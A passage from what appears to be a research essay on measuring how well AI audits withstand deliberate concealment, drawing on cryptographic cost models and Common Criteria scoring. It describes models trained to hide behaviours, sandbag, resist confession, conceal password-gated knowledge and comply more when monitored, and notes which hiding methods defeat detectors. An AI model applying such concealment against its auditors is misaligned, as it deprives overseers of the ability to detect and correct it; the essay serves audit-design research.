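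Bernstein also checked NIST's method against its source. An older estimate was that attacking Kyber-512 takes 2¹⁵¹ operations, and adding 40 bits makes that 2¹⁹¹. But the NTRU Prime document that NIST cited gives a figure of 2¹⁶⁹, memory included, for a somewhat larger scheme. The 22-bit discrepancy is good evidence that NIST's method counts some of the work twice. It doesn't prove that Kyber-512 misses category 1, because NIST needed only 6 extra bits, not 40.

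NIST defended its position in a December 2023 document. Bernstein criticised the document for assuming that memory-access overhead grows much faster than a January 2024 paper assumed. In May 2024, Bernstein (2024) reported that an improved attack by Zhao, Ding and Yang made this overhead "practically disappear". In a later message, Bernstein wrote that both NIST's calculations and its conclusions had now failed, and called for a retraction. CRYPTREC (2026), Japan's programme for evaluating cryptography, nevertheless judged that ML-KEM's versions have adequate security margins against known attacks. Many users can avoid the question by choosing a larger version, and Moody's announcement recommended the category 3 version as the default. In reply to the announcement, John Mattsson doubted that a few bits mattered in practice and pointed out that the larger version's keys and messages would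 slow things down.

Whoever is right about Kyber-512, NIST changed the weight it gave to memory partway through. In its 2022 selection report, NIST gave memory no weight when it placed NTRU in categories, which kept NTRU's smallest version out of the comparison. NIST later explained that the report only reflected the categories the designers had claimed. Testers of audits can avoid such arguments by fixing the weight of each resource before they measure anything and using the same weights for every audit.

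They should also be careful about applying a new measure of effort to old experiments. In 2020 NIST told people who wanted a new measure of attack effort that they must first give it confidence that the known attacks were optimised for that measure. This was sensible, because when researchers don't count memory, they design attacks that use a great deal of it. Counting the memory afterwards overstates the effort an attack needs, since a real attacker would redesign it to use less. Similarly, if an experiment didn't count a concealer's computing and the concealer used a lot of it, counting it afterwards would exaggerate the effort needed for concealment and make the audit look stronger than it is.

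### Security as a function of the cost model

Gupta and Rana suggest that cryptographers report security as a function of the cost model instead of choosing one model. They call this function a security profile. They describe each known attack by the resources it uses, such as time and memory, written as powers of two. A cost model gives each resource a weight, and the cost of an attack in bits is the weighted sum of its exponents. The profile shows the lowest cost of any known attack under each cost model.

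Their main example is ML-KEM-768, the middle version of the standard. The attack they consider takes about 2¹⁸⁶ steps and 2¹³² units of memory. With a weight of 1 on time and c on memory, the security of ML-KEM-768 is

S(c) = 186 + 132.18c bits.

Searching for an AES-192 key needs almost no memory, so its difficulty stays at 192 bits whatever weight c is given to memory. The difficulty of attacking ML-KEM-768 is 186 + 132.18c bits, which reaches 192 at c ≈ 0.045. ML-KEM-768 therefore meets the requirement for its category only when c is above that value.

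Gupta and Rana describe the crossing as weighting memory at 4.5% of time, which makes the ranking sound more fragile than it is. Because c multiplies an exponent, the attack's total effort is time × memoryᶜ, and at the crossing memory multiplies that effort by 2⁶, or 64. If each unit of memory instead added 0.045 time units, the total would be 2¹⁸⁶ + 0.045 × 2¹³², which is almost exactly 2¹⁸⁶, and the ranking would not change.

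The choice of cost model still makes a big difference:

| Cost model | ML-KEM-512 and AES-128 | ML-KEM-768 and AES-192 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computer, memory free (c = 0) | 118 and 128 bits | 186 and 192 bits |
| Ordinary computer, time × memory (c = 1) | 202 and 128 bits | 318 and 192 bits |
| Quantum computer, memory free | 107 and 64 bits | 169 and 96 bits |

Gupta and Rana give AES-128 a strength of 128 bits, where NIST gives 143, because they count the keys an attacker tries rather than the bit operations in each trial. They also contradict themselves about which national agencies include memory when estimating how hard an attack is, so their paper is a poor guide to the agencies' positions.

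They go on to ask whether any single rating could replace the profiles. They want it to have three properties:

- It is faithful: a scheme that does at least as well under every cost model, and better under some, never gets a lower rating.
- It is complete: it ranks every pair of schemes.
- It is model-independent: it doesn't change when someone rescales the prices, reorders the resources or adds a new resource to the list.

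Gupta and Rana prove that once two profiles cross, no rating of the kinds they consider has all three properties. This is partly because a rating that puts ML-KEM-768 above AES-192 is wrong at c = 0, and one that puts it below is wrong at c = 1. They acknowledge that this part of the argument is old and elementary.

The rest of the proof covers compromises between cost models. One is to average over them, but then somebody has to choose the weights. Treating all resources alike means weighting them equally, and the average then changes as soon as someone adds another resource, such as energy. Another is to take the lowest value under any cost model, which drops when someone adds a model that gives a lower one. The proof covers only weighted averages and this worst-case rating, so some other formula might avoid these problems.

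Pairs whose profiles don't cross are easy to rank. ML-KEM-1024, the largest version, ranks above ML-KEM-768 under every cost model that Gupta and Rana consider. Their software uses linear programming, a standard method for optimising under constraints, to check for crossings.

The same problem arises for audits whenever concealment takes more than one resource. Suppose the only known way to defeat audit A takes 200 hours of labour and one day of computing, and the only known way to defeat audit B takes 20 hours and 100 days. If a day of computing costs as much as one hour of labour, A is harder to defeat, at the equivalent of 201 hours of labour against 120. If it costs as much as ten hours, B is harder to defeat, at 1,020 hours against 210. A change in relative prices can therefore reverse the ranking even if the experimental results stay the same. The ranking is the same at every price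 only if defeating one audit takes at least as much of both resources as defeating the other, and more of at least one.

### Who is the attacker in an audit?

In cryptography the attacker is whoever tries to break the scheme. In an audit, the attacker could be either the concealer, who tries to defeat the audit, or the auditor, who tries to uncover what the concealer has hidden.

| | Concealer as attacker | Auditor as attacker |
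|---|---|---|
| Target of the attack | The audit | The concealed model |
| Held fixed | Auditors, access and hours | The concealment |
| Horizontal axis | Concealment budget | Auditing effort |
| Vertical axis | Detection rate, which falls | Detection rate, which rises |
| Effect of finding a better attack | Lowers the curve | Raises the curve |

Treating the concealer as the attacker gives the detection curve D(b). This curve suits a regulator deciding how much reassurance to take from a clean audit, which depends on how much concealment the audit could have withstood. Treating the auditor as the attacker suits a developer deciding how many hours of auditing to pay for.

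Treating the auditor as the attacker more closely resembles ordinary codebreaking, with the hidden property in place of the key. Auditors can check some of their guesses, for example by testing whether a model exploits an error they expect it to exploit. But effort and success don't follow a simple law here either. In the hidden-objective game, two teams with the same access to the same model needed 1.5 and 31 hours to find the objective.

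A measured D(b) may be too high because testers missed a better way to hide the property, whereas a curve over auditing effort may be too low because they missed a better audit. If both hiding and auditing methods improve from one test to the next, nobody can tell whether the result is too high or too low. This is a good reason to hold the audit fixed while measuring D(b).

A detection curve could fall all the way to the false-alarm rate as more effort goes into hiding a property. Theoretical computer scientists proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant some backdoors (hidden behaviours that a secret kind of input triggers) that no feasible audit can detect.

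## Choosing the unit of concealment effort

A detection curve that falls to the false-alarm rate after ten hours of concealment work is much more worrying than one that takes ten thousand hours to fall as far. But effort can be measured in units other than hours, and changing the unit can change how the same experiments rank.

### Four tests for a unit

A useful unit of concealment effort should pass four tests:

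- Testers can record it before they know the audit's result. Otherwise they may describe a concealment that fooled the audit as a large effort, and one that failed as a small effort.
- A larger amount allows everything that a smaller amount allowed. Without this, the true detection curve could rise.
- Another laboratory can reproduce it, by giving its own concealer the same means.
- It matches a resource that limits the concealer people are worried about. If that concealer has as much of the resource as it could ever use, only the far right of the curve matters.

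Most units pass the second test only if they measure the limit on effort rather than the amount spent, because extra training can make a model's hidden property easier to detect.

The same issue comes up in *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026), a theory of what evaluators can detect, given which inputs they and the examined model can tell apart. Mahran predicts that a larger budget for the examined model, such as better prompts or tools, never makes its concealment easier to detect. The prediction assumes that if the evaluator can't see through the concealment at a small budget, it can't at a larger one either. Mahran acknowledges that this assumption fails when the extra prompting or training breaks the concealment. Treating effort as an upper limit avoids this problem because the concealer can still use whatever worked with less.

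Here is how the main candidates do when testers treat each as a limit:

| Unit | Recorded in advance? | More allows all that less did? | Reproducible? | Who might run short of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Yes | Yes | Mostly | A concealer with little hardware |
| Examples or training steps | Yes | Yes | Only with the same model and settings | A concealer with little data |
| Size of the change to the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | A customer of a restricted training service |
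| Person-hours | If someone keeps a log | Yes | Poorly | An insider or a small team |
| Rounds of feedback from the audit | Yes | Yes | If the feedback is the same | Anyone without a copy of the audit |
| Size of the audited model | Yes | No | Yes | Nobody, once the model is chosen |
| Confession rate | Only by questioning the finished model | No | Partly | Nobody |

### Computation, steps and the size of the change

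Training computation is easy to log and has a market price. Testers can estimate it in arithmetic operations, using the rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter (adjustable number in the model) per token. Cedar, the broad sandbagger in the AI Security Institute's game, was made by training a 70-billion-parameter model on about 78 million tokens, which took roughly 6 × 70 billion × 78 million, or 3 × 10¹⁹, operations. Oak, the narrow sandbagger, trained for 38 hours, but testers can't convert that to operations without knowing the number of processors, their type and how busy they were. GPU-hours (hours of use of one AI processor) are more familiar than operations, but a new chip can do several times as much in an hour as an old one.

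Either count has to include failed attempts. If a red team trains 20 models and submits the best, it has used 20 training runs. Logging only the best model's run would make the audit look much easier to defeat than it was.

Steps and examples are even easier to record, but they are hard to compare across experimental set-ups. The same 1,000 steps take about nine times as much computation on a 70-billion-parameter model as on an 8-billion-parameter one. *AuditBench* implanted behaviours by training on either 6,000 conversations or 40,000 documents, which at eight per step is 750 or 5,000 steps. The models trained for 5,000 steps were easier to audit. Those steps implanted the behaviours and did not hide them, but steps of concealment training would be just as hard to compare across methods.

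The effect of a given number of training steps also depends on who does the training. Some developers try to make models resist retraining by people who want to remove the safeguards. *TamperBench* (2026) cites an observation that developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers find that the best withstand only several hundred. The outside testers probably chose more effective training settings. A concealment budget of 1,000 steps could likewise hide a property much better in one laboratory than in another.

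A limit on the size of the change to the model would be the closest equivalent of ε in image tests. Researchers often train a model by adding an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The adapter's rank limits how complicated a change it can make. A rank-64 adapter can make every change that a rank-8 adapter can, so rank passes the first three tests, arguably better than any other unit. But someone who can retrain a model can usually change as much of it as they like, so rank would limit few real concealers. One exception is a customer of a company that lets outsiders train only small adapters.

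### Person-hours and rounds of feedback

Person-hours include the time people spend working out what to try, which a measure of computation misses. They would also put the concealer's effort in the same unit as the auditors'. Taylor and colleagues limited their auditors' person-hours, but they restricted the red team's methods rather than its hours.

Even the auditors' hours were an incomplete count, because the clock started when they received the models and left out any time they took beforehand to prepare and check their techniques. A log of a concealer's hours needs an explicit rule for whether to count preparation, tool-building and abandoned attempts, since any of these could take longer than the final run.

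The bigger problem is that some people get more done in an hour than others. The auditing teams in the hidden-objective game differed widely in speed, and concealers presumably vary as much. AI agents make the count even less meaningful. If someone spends ten minutes instructing a group of agents that then works all night, the log shows a sixth of a person-hour. Testers need to record which agents the concealer used and how much compute those agents used.

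Concealment effort can be counted in rounds of feedback. In each round, the concealer submits a model to the audit and learns something about the result. This unit suits cases where an outside auditor controls access to the audit and can limit the number of rounds. Laboratories can reproduce it if they hold the type of feedback constant, because a yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, while a full report could show exactly which clue revealed the hidden property.

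The sandbagging game shows that rounds are hard to count. The red team had one round of feedback when it used the practice results to choose its method for the final game. The rules also let it optimise its models directly against text-based detection methods like those it expected the auditors to use. Practice against a substitute can be nearly as good as practice against the audit itself, so testers should count it too. If an automated audit is public, a concealer can run it as often as it likes, so feedback is no longer limited.

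Still, this unit makes some published results easier to interpret. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes an audit that reads concealed knowledge from a model's internal activity, and states that the audit works for models not trained to evade it. When effort is measured in rounds of feedback, this is a result at zero rounds, and the detection rate after one round is unknown.

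### Is a larger model a greater effort?

Larger models might be better at hiding things, which would make model size a convenient unit of concealment effort. *Seamless Deception* (Ashok, Armstrong and May, March 2026) tested this with models that concealed their knowledge of a harmless topic, such as athletes or wars, unless the user gave a password. Some models were trained to do this, while others only had a short instruction in their prompt.

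The detector was a one-billion-parameter language model trained to judge whether a text came from a concealing or an honest model. It read stories unrelated to the hidden topics, because a real auditor wouldn't know which topic to ask about. Half of the test stories came from honest models, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

On models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, the detector was right 98% of the time about trained concealment and 63% about concealment by instruction. When tested on a model and a topic it had never seen, it still scored above 95% on trained concealment but failed in most cases of concealment by instruction. The training had made the models' writing less fluent and more repetitive. Ten graduate students who tried the same task scored 70% and 64%, a difference small enough to be chance.

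With an accuracy of 63% per story, an auditor can judge a model more accurately by collecting many of its stories and going with the majority verdict. With 100 stories, that verdict would be right more than 99% of the time if the errors were independent and equally common for both kinds of model. The errors probably aren't independent, since a detector that misjudges one story by a model may well misjudge the rest. If the accuracy per story is only 50%, collecting more stories doesn't help.

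Ashok and colleagues then varied model size, using six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The detector caught trained concealment at every size, but did worse on concealment by instruction as the models grew. With Llama3-70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5, it did no better than chance on concealment by instruction, even after training on stories from the same model. Using larger detectors, with up to 70 billion parameters, did not help.

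The result for the largest models is less conclusive than it looks. The detector gave the same label to every story, so it had failed to learn the task, and the stories may still have contained traces. Ashok and colleagues also give no sizes for the GPT models, so only one model of stated size supports the finding that detection fails from about 70 billion parameters upwards. Larger models may simply follow an instruction about athletes more precisely, so that it doesn't affect stories about other subjects.

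Detection can also get easier as models get larger. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had models argue for right and wrong answers to factual questions, and trained probes on the models' internal activity to tell the two apart. The probes performed at chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters and reached 70–80% accuracy on those with more than 7 billion. The two studies don't contradict each other, because these models argued for wrong answers on request, had no hidden property, and had at most 14 billion parameters. Together, the studies suggest that the effect of size depends on what the auditor examines.

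Model size is therefore better treated as a separate variable than as effort. The detection curve holds the starting model fixed, and working harder at concealment doesn't change that model's size. To measure the effect of size, testers should produce a separate curve for each size. But if an AI agent does the hiding, its capability belongs in the record of the concealer's resources, like the skill of a human team.

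The study also shows why testers should measure effort as a limit rather than the amount used. An instruction takes no training computation, yet it was harder to detect than concealment that took hours of training. If testers plotted detection against the computation each concealer used, detection would rise from 63% to 98%. If they plotted it against the most computation a concealer was allowed to use, the instruction would be available at every limit, so the curve would start at 63% and stay there or fall. Training computation would then be a poor unit, because the most effective concealment tested uses none.

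### Why the confession rate is not effort

Some researchers measure how well a model resists questioning, for example by its confession rate, the share of answers in which it admits the hidden behaviour. A lower rate suggests that the behaviour is better hidden, but the rate is a result of the concealer's effort, so it is a poor unit for the horizontal axis. One team might reach a rate of 1% in ten hours and another in a thousand, and both would appear at the same point.

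If the audit relies on confessions, the curve becomes circular. Suppose an audit asks a model 50 questions and reports a hidden property if any answer admits to one. If the model confesses in a share r of its answers, independently each time, the detection rate is

1 − (1 − r)⁵⁰.

This gives a detection rate of 99.5% for a confession rate of 10%, 78% for 3% and about 40% for 1%. The curve plots the audit's success against the result of a smaller version of the same audit, so anyone could draw it without running an audit, and it isn't a finding.

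An audit that doesn't rely on confessions avoids the circularity, but the confession rate may then be only weakly related to how hard the model is to audit. In *AuditBench*, an auditing agent reliably found behaviours such as flattery through ordinary conversation, although the models rarely confessed to them. Resistance to questioning is still worth reporting as a check that the concealment had some effect.

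### Adding up points: attack potential in Common Criteria

None of these units covers everything a concealer might use, but they could be combined into a score. Security certifiers have done this for years. Under Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of computer products, evaluators look for ways to break a product and rate each one by its attack potential, the effort an attacker would need. They give points for five factors and add them up, following Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022). The right-hand column here gives each factor's closest equivalent for a concealer.

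| Factor | Points | Equivalent for a concealer |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | Time spent on hiding |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (experts in several fields) | Skill of the people or AI agents |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (known to a few individuals) | Knowledge of the audit |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited access) to 10 (at least a month's access, or 100 samples) | Rounds of feedback needed |
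| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several kinds made to order) | Computing |

An attack that scores up to 9 points requires "Basic" attack potential. The next bands are "Enhanced-Basic" (10–13), "Moderate" (14–19), "High" (20–24) and "Beyond High" (25 or more). A product evaluated for the highest level of resistance fails if any attack scoring below 25 points succeeds.

A single total makes it possible to set a pass mark, but very different attacks can have the same total. An amateur who needs more than six months, with public information and ordinary equipment, scores 19 points. A group of experts in several fields who need only a day, but also closely guarded design information, also scores 19, with 8 points for expertise and 11 for the information. Both attacks are rated "Moderate". Companies worried about insiders or patient amateurs would want to know which attack it was, but they can't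 learn this from the total.

The scale also fixes how factors such as expertise and time trade off against each other. An expert working for one day scores 6 points and a layman working for two months scores 7, so the two count as nearly equal. Common Criteria acknowledges that attackers can often substitute one factor for another, and that the points are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. The scale ignores some differences entirely, scoring seven months the same as ten years, and ten proficient people working for a month the same as one.

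Certifiers already use more than one points scale. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, publishes one for smartcards, and *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026) compares it with the general scale. A product whose easiest successful attack scores 22 points resists attackers of up to "Moderate" potential on the general scale, but only "Enhanced-Basic" on the smartcard scale. O'Donoghue, who chairs a group of attack experts at GlobalPlatform, an industry body for secure devices, warns that people apply the smartcard method where it was never meant to be used because there are few established alternatives.

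Attacks made of several parts are particularly hard to score. O'Donoghue describes an attack on the protected area of a phone's processor that needed four separate vulnerabilities. Finding each one scored only 6 to 8 points. Rating them separately makes the attack look easy, but adding the four scores gives 24 to 32 and may count the same expert four times. The same problem would arise if a concealer combined several ways of hiding a property. The slides also list AI agents as a new topic in estimating how long an attack takes, so certifiers haven't settled how to account for them either.

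The five factors make a good checklist for people who test audits, and they should record all five for every concealment. But there is no good reason to add up points for the factors, because nobody has evidence for how many points to assign in an audit.

### When the order depends on a price

Prices are a more transparent way to combine resources than points, but they can reverse an order too, as the price of memory did for encryption schemes in *GAUGE*. Suppose concealer X uses 100 GPU-hours and 2 person-hours, and concealer Y uses 5 GPU-hours and 60 person-hours. If one person-hour costs as much as p GPU-hours, their total costs in GPU-hours are

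X: 100 + 2p

Y: 5 + 60p.

The totals are equal when 58p = 95, so p is about 1.64. X made the greater effort if p is lower than that, and Y did if p is higher.

At ordinary wages, there is little doubt that X takes less effort than Y. If labour costs $60 an hour and a GPU-hour costs $3, then p is 20, and the totals are 140 for X and 1,205 for Y. But if AI agents could do each person-hour of work for the cost of one GPU-hour, the totals would be 102 for X and 65 for Y. The order could also reverse for a concealer with plenty of staff but few processors, who might value a person-hour at less than 1.64 GPU-hours.

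The price can change the detection curve. Suppose the audit detects 80% of the models hidden by X's method and 50% of those hidden by Y's. With p = 20, the measured curve is at 80% from a budget of 140 and drops to 50% at 1,205. With p = 1, it is at 50% from a budget of 65, and X's method has no effect on it because Y's needs a smaller budget and is harder to detect. At a budget of 500, the same experiments therefore give a detection rate of 80% with p = 20 and 50% with p = 1.

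Testers should choose one primary unit before the first audit, based on the kind of concealment they are worried about. For an employee acting alone, the best unit is probably person-hours. A large developer trying to get a model past a regulator is unlikely to be short of labour or computing, so rounds of feedback are a better choice. If testers worry that ordinary training might unintentionally teach a model to hide something, training computation is the closest fit.

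Researchers should also limit the other resources and publish a full record of their use, including what was spent on failed attempts. A limit of 100 GPU-hours does little to restrict effort if the concealer may also use unlimited labour. The other limits must never shrink as the primary budget grows. A budget of 100 GPU-hours and 2 person-hours doesn't allow everything that 5 GPU-hours and 60 person-hours does, so the two budgets can't be points on one curve over GPU-hours.

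Finally, testers should state in advance a plausible range of conversion rates between GPU-hours and person-hours, and check whether the order of the concealments by effort changes within that range. If it does, they should publish a second plot, with effort calculated at a rate that gives the other order. For X and Y, one plot is enough if the range is 10 to 50 GPU-hours per person-hour, but testers need two if they extend the range down to, say, 1 to allow for cheap AI labour.

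## Building a series of models hidden with increasing effort

Once testers have a unit of effort, they need a series of models to audit, in which a concealer hides the same properties with increasing effort while everything else stays the same. Each level of concealment effort that the testers try is called a rung. Nobody has published a complete series. *AuditBench* comes closest, and its researchers ran into many of the problems that anyone building a series has to solve.

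### AuditBench gives an order, not a scale

*AuditBench* covers 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers implanted each behaviour in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, by training on example conversations and by training on documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained each version not to confess to its behaviour, using two methods separately, which makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

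The March 2026 announcement of *AuditBench* reports that, before the training against confession, models that had learned their behaviour from conversations admitted it in about 9% of answers, and models that had learned it from documents did so in about 51%. After the more effective of the two methods, the rates were about 1% and 2%. These last two figures probably predate a correction to the models, but the latest version of the paper reports the same pattern.

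An AI agent audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. Its average success rate at identifying the behaviour, across all sets of tools, was 51.3% on the easiest group (document-trained models with the weaker training against confession) and 22.2% on the hardest (conversation-trained models with the stronger training).

These two rates aren't points on one curve, partly because the groups learned their behaviours in different ways. The two kinds of concealment training are also different methods, not different amounts of one method, and "weaker" and "stronger" describe their results rather than the effort they took.

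Detection rates alone don't show how robust an audit is to extra hiding effort. Suppose an audit detects 50% of models after the weaker training and 25% after the stronger. If the stronger training took twice the effort, doubling the effort was enough to halve the detection rate. If it took 100 times the effort, the audit is fairly robust. If it took less effort, the weaker training doesn't affect the curve, because any concealer able to do the weaker training could do the stronger one instead.

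### Defining success and fixing the auditor

A better series starts with a written definition of the property and of what an auditor must report to get credit for finding it. The agent in *AuditBench* investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens and then submits up to ten guesses. Another language model compares the guesses with the true behaviour, and one match is enough for credit.

With ten guesses, the agent can match a planted behaviour by luck. If each guess had an independent 2% chance of matching by accident, at least one would match in 18% of runs, which isn't far below the 22.2% on the hardest group. The 2% is invented, but testers could measure the real figure by running the same agent on clean models and counting how often its guesses match a behaviour on the list. *AuditBench* has no clean models, and its agent is told that someone has planted a behaviour, so the agent can't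 conclude that a model is clean. A detection-curve experiment needs to let the agent reach that conclusion.

The criterion also has to cover findings that are true but irrelevant. The researchers did not remove Llama's existing odd habits, and they acknowledge that the agent may report real problems that nobody planted.

Next, testers should use the same auditor throughout and publish its resources: the version of its underlying model, the token limit, the tools and the number of guesses. Readers need these details to interpret a detection rate, because a better auditor can raise the rate even when the properties are equally well hidden. For example, the basic *AuditBench* agent, which can only chat with the model it audits, succeeded in 35.5% of runs. In a comment on *your model organisms might be fried*, a post by researchers at Arcadia Alignment, another team reported that a new tool raises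 the average to 73%.

The same auditor has to test every model in the series. If a company withdraws the auditing agent's underlying model halfway through the experiment, the testers will have to repeat the earlier audits with a new auditor.

### Spacing the rungs

The series should start at zero effort, with a model whose property nobody has tried to hide. A property can be hard to find simply because it is obscure, and only auditing this model can measure that difficulty on its own.

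The zero rung also shows how much there is to find. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) trained models to withhold certain flaws they notice in code. Before this training, the model found about 71% of the harder flaws in the test set. So a method that gets a concealing model to report 60% of the harder flaws may sound mediocre, but it has recovered most of what the model knew.

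Above zero, the effort levels should increase by a constant factor. Suppose testers want four levels from 1 to 1,000 GPU-hours, and the audit's detection rate falls sharply at 20. With levels at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, the testers would learn that the drop came between 10 and 100. With equally spaced levels at 1, 334, 667 and 1,000, they would learn only that it came between 1 and 334.

Extra rungs in the lower part of the range add little to the compute needed for concealment. Hiding one property at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 GPU-hours takes 1,111 GPU-hours, 90% of it at the top rung. Adding rungs at about 3, 32 and 316 raises the total by 32%, to about 1,460. The auditing work grows faster, because an audit takes the same amount of work at every rung. Counting the zero rung, the testers would run eight sets of audits instead of five.

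It is safer to build each model in the series separately than to train one model for 1,000 GPU-hours and keep copies from hours 1, 10 and 100, although keeping copies would save some computing. A concealer with only 10 hours would probably plan differently from one with 1,000, so the copy from hour 10 would reflect a partly completed long plan rather than the best use of 10 hours.

### Making the models independent

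Each level of hiding effort needs several models that differ in ways that affect how well auditing tools work. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any conversation about the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Tools that read a model's internal activity still did much better on some models than on others with the same quirk.

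Repeating the training with the data in a different order made little difference. Testers may therefore learn hardly more from ten models that differ only in this way than from one. The evidence is thin, since Szablewski and colleagues repeated the training for only one quirk, and the tools did poorly on most versions of it anyway.

Testers should instead vary the property and, if they can, the way of implanting it, and use the same mix at every rung. Ten properties and two ways of implanting them make 20 models per rung, or 100 across five rungs. If testers used the easier way of implanting at the low rungs and the harder one at the high rungs, detection would fall even if the concealment did nothing. The comparison between the easiest and hardest groups in *AuditBench* has this flaw.

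### Giving clean controls the same training

Unmodified models make poor clean controls. Training a model on a narrow subject changes its internal activity in recognisable ways, even on unrelated text, as the title of *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) suggests. If only the models with hidden properties have had extra training, an auditor could get a perfect score by picking out the trained models, without finding any of the hidden properties.

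*AuditBench* nearly supplied an example. The researchers searched 11,060 audit transcripts for unplanned oddities and found 2,240, about a fifth, in which the model answered and then invented the user's next message. All but five came from models with the stronger training against confession. The cause was a mistake in the training data, which the researchers corrected before retraining the affected models and repeating every experiment in the paper. On the worst-affected model, the share of responses flagged as containing an invented message fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining few were classifier errors.

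If a test had included unmodified clean models, an auditor who noticed the invented messages could have flagged the faulty models and passed all the clean ones. Clean models put through the same faulty training would have invented messages too, and the auditor would have raised false alarms.

Every rung therefore needs its own clean controls. Testers can train these models on neutral material instead of the hidden property, then give them the same concealment training as the other models on that rung. The controls shouldn't have conspicuous quirks of their own, because these would make them decoys like those in the sandbagging game and could raise the false-alarm rate for reasons unrelated to concealment.

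Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) show in *Training Natural Schemers* what a matched control can reveal. They gave a model several traits, such as caring more about helping users than about company rules, and measured whether it followed company policy more often when monitored. They then trained it further, rewarding good work and compliance with the policy. The control had been taught how monitoring works, but not the other traits.

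In a sales task, before the further training, the model with the traits followed the policy in 9.9% of monitored sessions and in none of the unmonitored ones. The control had a much bigger gap, at 47.3% and 12.1%, so the first model's gap is not good evidence that the traits had an effect. The further training widened the gap for the model with the traits in all three tasks. The control showed no such gap in two tasks but some in the third, so in that task the traits were not the only possible cause. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues ran the further training four times in each task, which makes a one-off accident less likely.

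### Checking that the property is still there

Training a model to conceal a property can also weaken that property. The detection rate then falls because there is less to find, rather than because the property is better hidden. Someone outside the audit team should test the final version of every model in the series to check that the property hasn't weakened.

A test of general ability doesn't show whether a model still has its implanted behaviour. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers took models with an implanted behaviour and continued training them on harmless, unrelated material. The behaviour faded towards its level in the original model, while scores on a difficult science test recovered. This was a single run, but anyone who looked only at the science scores would have thought the models had improved.

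Sheshadri and colleagues' replication of the grader-pleasing model includes a more suitable check. They tested ten of the invented grading errors, five that they had trained the model to exploit and five that they had kept out of that training. For each error they wrote 100 prompts that invited the model to exploit it. After each stage of training, they ran these prompts and 100 automated interrogations. The last stage, training against confession, cut confessions to almost zero but left the exploitation rate roughly where it was, so the model had become better at hiding the behavior but still had it.

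If the hidden property is knowledge, testers have to check that the model still has it. Finke and colleagues, who call this retention, looked for the correct answer in the model's private reasoning, which the team trying to extract the answer couldn't see. If the answer isn't there, failing to extract it is weak evidence about how well the extraction method works.

*AuditBench* tested each model on 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour, and all 56 models showed the behaviour more often than the original Llama did. This shows that the behaviours are present but not, as Szablewski and colleagues point out, that they are equally strong in each version. Suppose a model shows its behaviour in 40% of relevant conversations at one rung and 5% at the next. An auditor who has ten such conversations would have a 99% chance of seeing it at least once at the first rung and a 40% chance at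 the second, even if the model made no attempt to hide it.

Making a behaviour rarer is arguably one way to hide it. Testers can settle this in advance by setting a minimum rate at which every model must show the behaviour, then publishing the actual rates. Szablewski and colleagues kept the rates for nearly all versions of a quirk within 6 percentage points of the rate for a reference version. They recommend matching and reporting these rates as a minimum standard.

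### Checking for damage

Models that show a behaviour equally often can still differ in ways that affect an audit. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compares two models with the same false beliefs about baking cakes. Both expressed the beliefs about 71% of the time, but one answered ordinary questions by repeating itself. A tool that translates a model's internal activity into text produced words related to the false beliefs less often for this damaged model than for the healthy one. Across 19 models of this kind, the tool's success had a rank correlation of 0.76 with scores on a general knowledge test.

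Longer concealment training may damage a model more. If the damage also makes the model harder to read, the detection curve would fall even if the training had hidden nothing. Most developers would notice damage such as a model repeating itself, so a concealer could hardly get away with it. Testers should therefore require every model to keep a stated share of its original ability. *AuditBench* reports that three of its retrained models kept 95.4% of the original's performance on instruction-following tests.

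Damage can also make an audit look more effective than it is. The Arcadia researchers collected 18,584 responses from smaller copies of the document-trained *AuditBench* models and found that 15.2% mentioned fictional names from the training documents. They examined 300 of these, and in 41% the mention had nothing to do with the question. About half of that 41% also stated the hidden behaviour as a fact. If the 300 were typical, about 3% of all responses revealed the hidden behaviour unprompted, so an auditor would probably find it by reading 100 answers on any topic. The tool that reached 73% looks for such leaks, which might not occur in a model that acquired a hidden goal in some other way.

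Wang and colleagues also test whether a behaviour appears only when its trigger is present, by removing the trigger from the prompt and asking again. A model that shows the behaviour everywhere is easy to catch, however much effort went into hiding it.

### Counting the concealer's work

When a model fails one of these checks, the testers should drop it from the series but keep the hours spent on it in the log, as with any failed attempt. It is also easy to undercount the effort of finding a method. Suppose a red team spends 90 hours working out how to hide a property and then 10 hours applying the method to each of ten models. The average is 19 hours per model, but a team hiding the property in only one model would have needed 100, so all ten models should be plotted at 100 hours. If the red team publishes its method, later teams will need only 10 hours. Each curve should therefore include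 a date and a list of the methods that were public at the time.

Testers also need a rule for whether to count effort spent on mistakes. *AuditBench* trained half of its models twice because of faulty data, and a real concealer might or might not have made the same mistake. The safest course is to report total effort both with and without the first attempt.

A single method is unlikely to show how well someone could hide a property with a given amount of effort. In experiments by Szablewski and colleagues, an auditing tool identified the quirk 10.8% of the time in models built one way and 6.0% of the time in models built another way, even though the first way took far more computing. Nobody was trying to hide anything in these models, but concealment methods could differ in the same way.

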